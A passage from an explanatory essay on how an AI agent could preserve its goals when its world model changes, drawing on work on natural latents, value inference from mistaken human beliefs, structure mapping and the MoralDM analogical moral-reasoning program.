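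Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, offer a way to translate such quantities without counting links. They study latent variables, the quantities a model uses to explain its observations. Two agents make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable must fully account for the connection between X₁ and X₂. They ask when the first agent can be certain that its variable Λ is a function of the other agent's variable, whatever that variable is. If the first agent is the old model and the second is the new one, this function computes the old quantity from the new one, as the translation requires.

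They prove that the guarantee holds exactly when Λ meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The other agent's variable accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so it must determine anything they have in common. This includes Λ, because either part alone determines it. Conversely, the other agent could use X₁ or X₂ as its variable, so the guarantee fails unless each of them determines Λ.

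The theorem also holds approximately. In one example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails was more common, then does the same again. The second batch nearly determines the result of the first, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, so the coin's bias determines that result to within about 0.12 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell's main example is the temperature of a gas. Any moderately large portion of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, distant portions are nearly independent. This suggests how de Blanc's agent could keep its temperature goal even if nothing in its new model corresponds to individual atoms. If the new model makes the same predictions as the old one about separate portions of gas and explains why their temperature estimates agree, the temperature is a function of whatever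 the new model uses in that explanation.

The theorem does not always separate temperature from the thermometer reading. If the thermometer is infallible in both models, each quantity determines the other, and both meet the two conditions. Suppose instead that the room is equally likely to be cold or warm, and that the thermometer shows the wrong one 10 per cent of the time. Any portion of the air still determines the temperature, but it leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the reading, so the reading fails the redundancy condition no matter how many devices depend on it.

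This improves on counting links, but the result depends on which observations the agent uses. If X₁ is the alarm and X₂ is the log, the reading meets both conditions and the temperature does not. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which parts of the world a word refers to.

An agent could also get more information from the people who gave it the goal. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, analyse how to infer a person's values from feedback that may rest on mistaken beliefs. In their model, a person's score for an event is the sum of the values of its features, each weighted by how strongly the person believes the feature is present.

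In the thermometer example, suppose a warm room has an unknown value w and a reading of 20 degrees has an unknown value r. If a person gives a score of 1 when both are present and 0 when neither is, we learn only that w + r = 1. If the person also gives 0 to a room they know is cold although the thermometer shows 20 degrees, then r = 0 and w = 1. No number of ordinary cases, where the room and the reading agree, would have settled this. Lang and Forré prove that this kind of ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about what they observe span, in the sense of linear algebra, all the combinations of features that can occur. But someone has to think of the cold-room case and judge it correctly before the agent acts on the wrong goal.

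Lang and Forré also consider what to do when nobody knows exactly which features a person uses. A different set of features can be enough, provided a linear translation turns them into the person's features and agrees with the person's beliefs about the observations. They suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might supply such features, but they have not yet tested this preliminary proposal.

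### Attributes and objects that split

A goal may also depend on an attribute, which is a problem for a theory that discards attributes. Suppose an agent collects red blocks, and its new model describes surfaces by the wavelengths of light they reflect. SME can keep RED(block) if it belongs to a larger structure, but the only such structure in the old model may be that a red block causes a certain signal in the agent's camera. Anything that causes that signal is then a candidate match, including a white block under a red lamp. Attributes often connect to the rest of a model mainly through the agent's sensors, so a structural match can shift the goal towards the sensor reading, as it did with the thermometer.

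A different difficulty arises when one object in the old model corresponds to several in the new one. Suppose an agent has the goal of keeping a device's battery charged, and then learns that the battery consists of two cells. Researchers broadly agree that people's analogies match things one-to-one, according to *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought* (2025). A one-to-one mapping would match the battery with only one of the cells, and the agent might then let the other run down.

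De Blanc's φ handles this better because it translates whole states and can map several new states to the same old one. The new model has four states: both cells charged, both empty, and two in which only one cell is charged. If the device needs both cells, it doesn't work in the two mixed states, just as it didn't when the old battery was empty, so φ should map them to the old empty state. If one cell is enough, φ should map them to the old charged state. In either case, the predictions determine the mapping in a way that fits the purpose of the goal.

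Predictions can't settle every case in which a concept splits in two. Suppose an agent has to protect a particular person, and a machine makes a perfect copy of that person. The original and the copy behave the same way, so comparing predictions doesn't show whether the agent should protect one of them or both. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, places such problems on a continuum from a repainted car, which is obviously still a car, to extreme changes of ontology, where it isn't clear what to do.

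### Moral judgements by analogy

Researchers have used structure mapping to carry moral judgements from one situation to another, which is the closest existing work to using it for goals. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes MoralDM, a program that models how people decide moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, redirecting a convoy of food trucks to a second refugee camp would save 1,000 people there but cause 100 deaths in the first. People tended not to redirect the convoy.

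MoralDM can reach the same decision by analogy. SME matches the dilemma with an earlier one, in which moving road-safety funds from one area to another would save 200 lives a year but lose 50. MoralDM had decided not to move the funds, and the candidate inference is that it should leave the convoy alone. MoralDM compares each new dilemma with every one it has already solved and picks the choice that most of the sufficiently similar ones support. It also applies a set of moral rules, and their answer takes precedence if it differs from the one reached by analogy.

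MoralDM gave the same answers as people in all 8 dilemmas in one test and in 11 of 12 in another. In the second test, it got 8 answers right using rules alone and 11 using analogy alone. The researchers then tested analogy alone with between one and seven solved dilemmas in memory. As that number rose, the program answered more dilemmas correctly and left fewer unanswered, but its share of wrong answers did not fall. It went from 18 to 25 per cent, a change that was not statistically significant.

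Dehghani and colleagues argue that the more similar two dilemmas are in structure, the more likely the right decision in one is to be right in the other. Later work on MoralDM, *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (Blass and Forbus, 2015), used a pair of dilemmas that shows why this can fail. In both, a bomb is about to kill nine guests in a restaurant. Someone could save them in the first dilemma by throwing the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest, and in the second by throwing a guest onto the bomb, which would kill that guest. The two have almost the same structure and the same numbers of deaths, but people generally found the first action acceptable and the second unacceptable. One explanation is that the death is a side effect in the first case and the means of saving the others in the second. A mapping between the two dilemmas could therefore preserve nearly every relation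 and still transfer the wrong judgement.

Blass and Forbus tested their version of the program on four such pairs, so every dilemma had a close counterpart with the opposite answer. The program rejected a match if a candidate inference contradicted a known fact about the new dilemma. It could also merge solved dilemmas into generalisations, which give more weight to what the cases share. Blass (2016), in *Interactive Learning and Analogical Chaining for Moral and Commonsense Reasoning*, explains that this makes the program less likely to accept matches between cases that have similar features but differ morally. The version that used generalisations answered each of the eight dilemmas correctly when it had the other seven to draw on.

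MoralDM had a lot of help with the matching. It had already used rules to work out whether each action used a death as a means, and every solved dilemma came with a justification of the correct choice. Blass and Forbus call the results preliminary because they tested only eight dilemmas, all of one general type. MoralDM also describes every dilemma in the same vocabulary, so it never has to translate a value into a new world model.

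Still, the check for contradictions could help an agent that has to do so. If "temperature" corresponds to the thermometer reading, one candidate inference is that the reading makes people comfortable, which is false in the new model. If it corresponds to the energy of the air molecules, the inferences about the alarm, the log and the report are all true, provided indirect causes count. The check would therefore rule out the thermometer, even if somebody connected a hundred devices to it. It would not rule out the heater's coil, because the coil indirectly causes everything that temperature causes in the old model.
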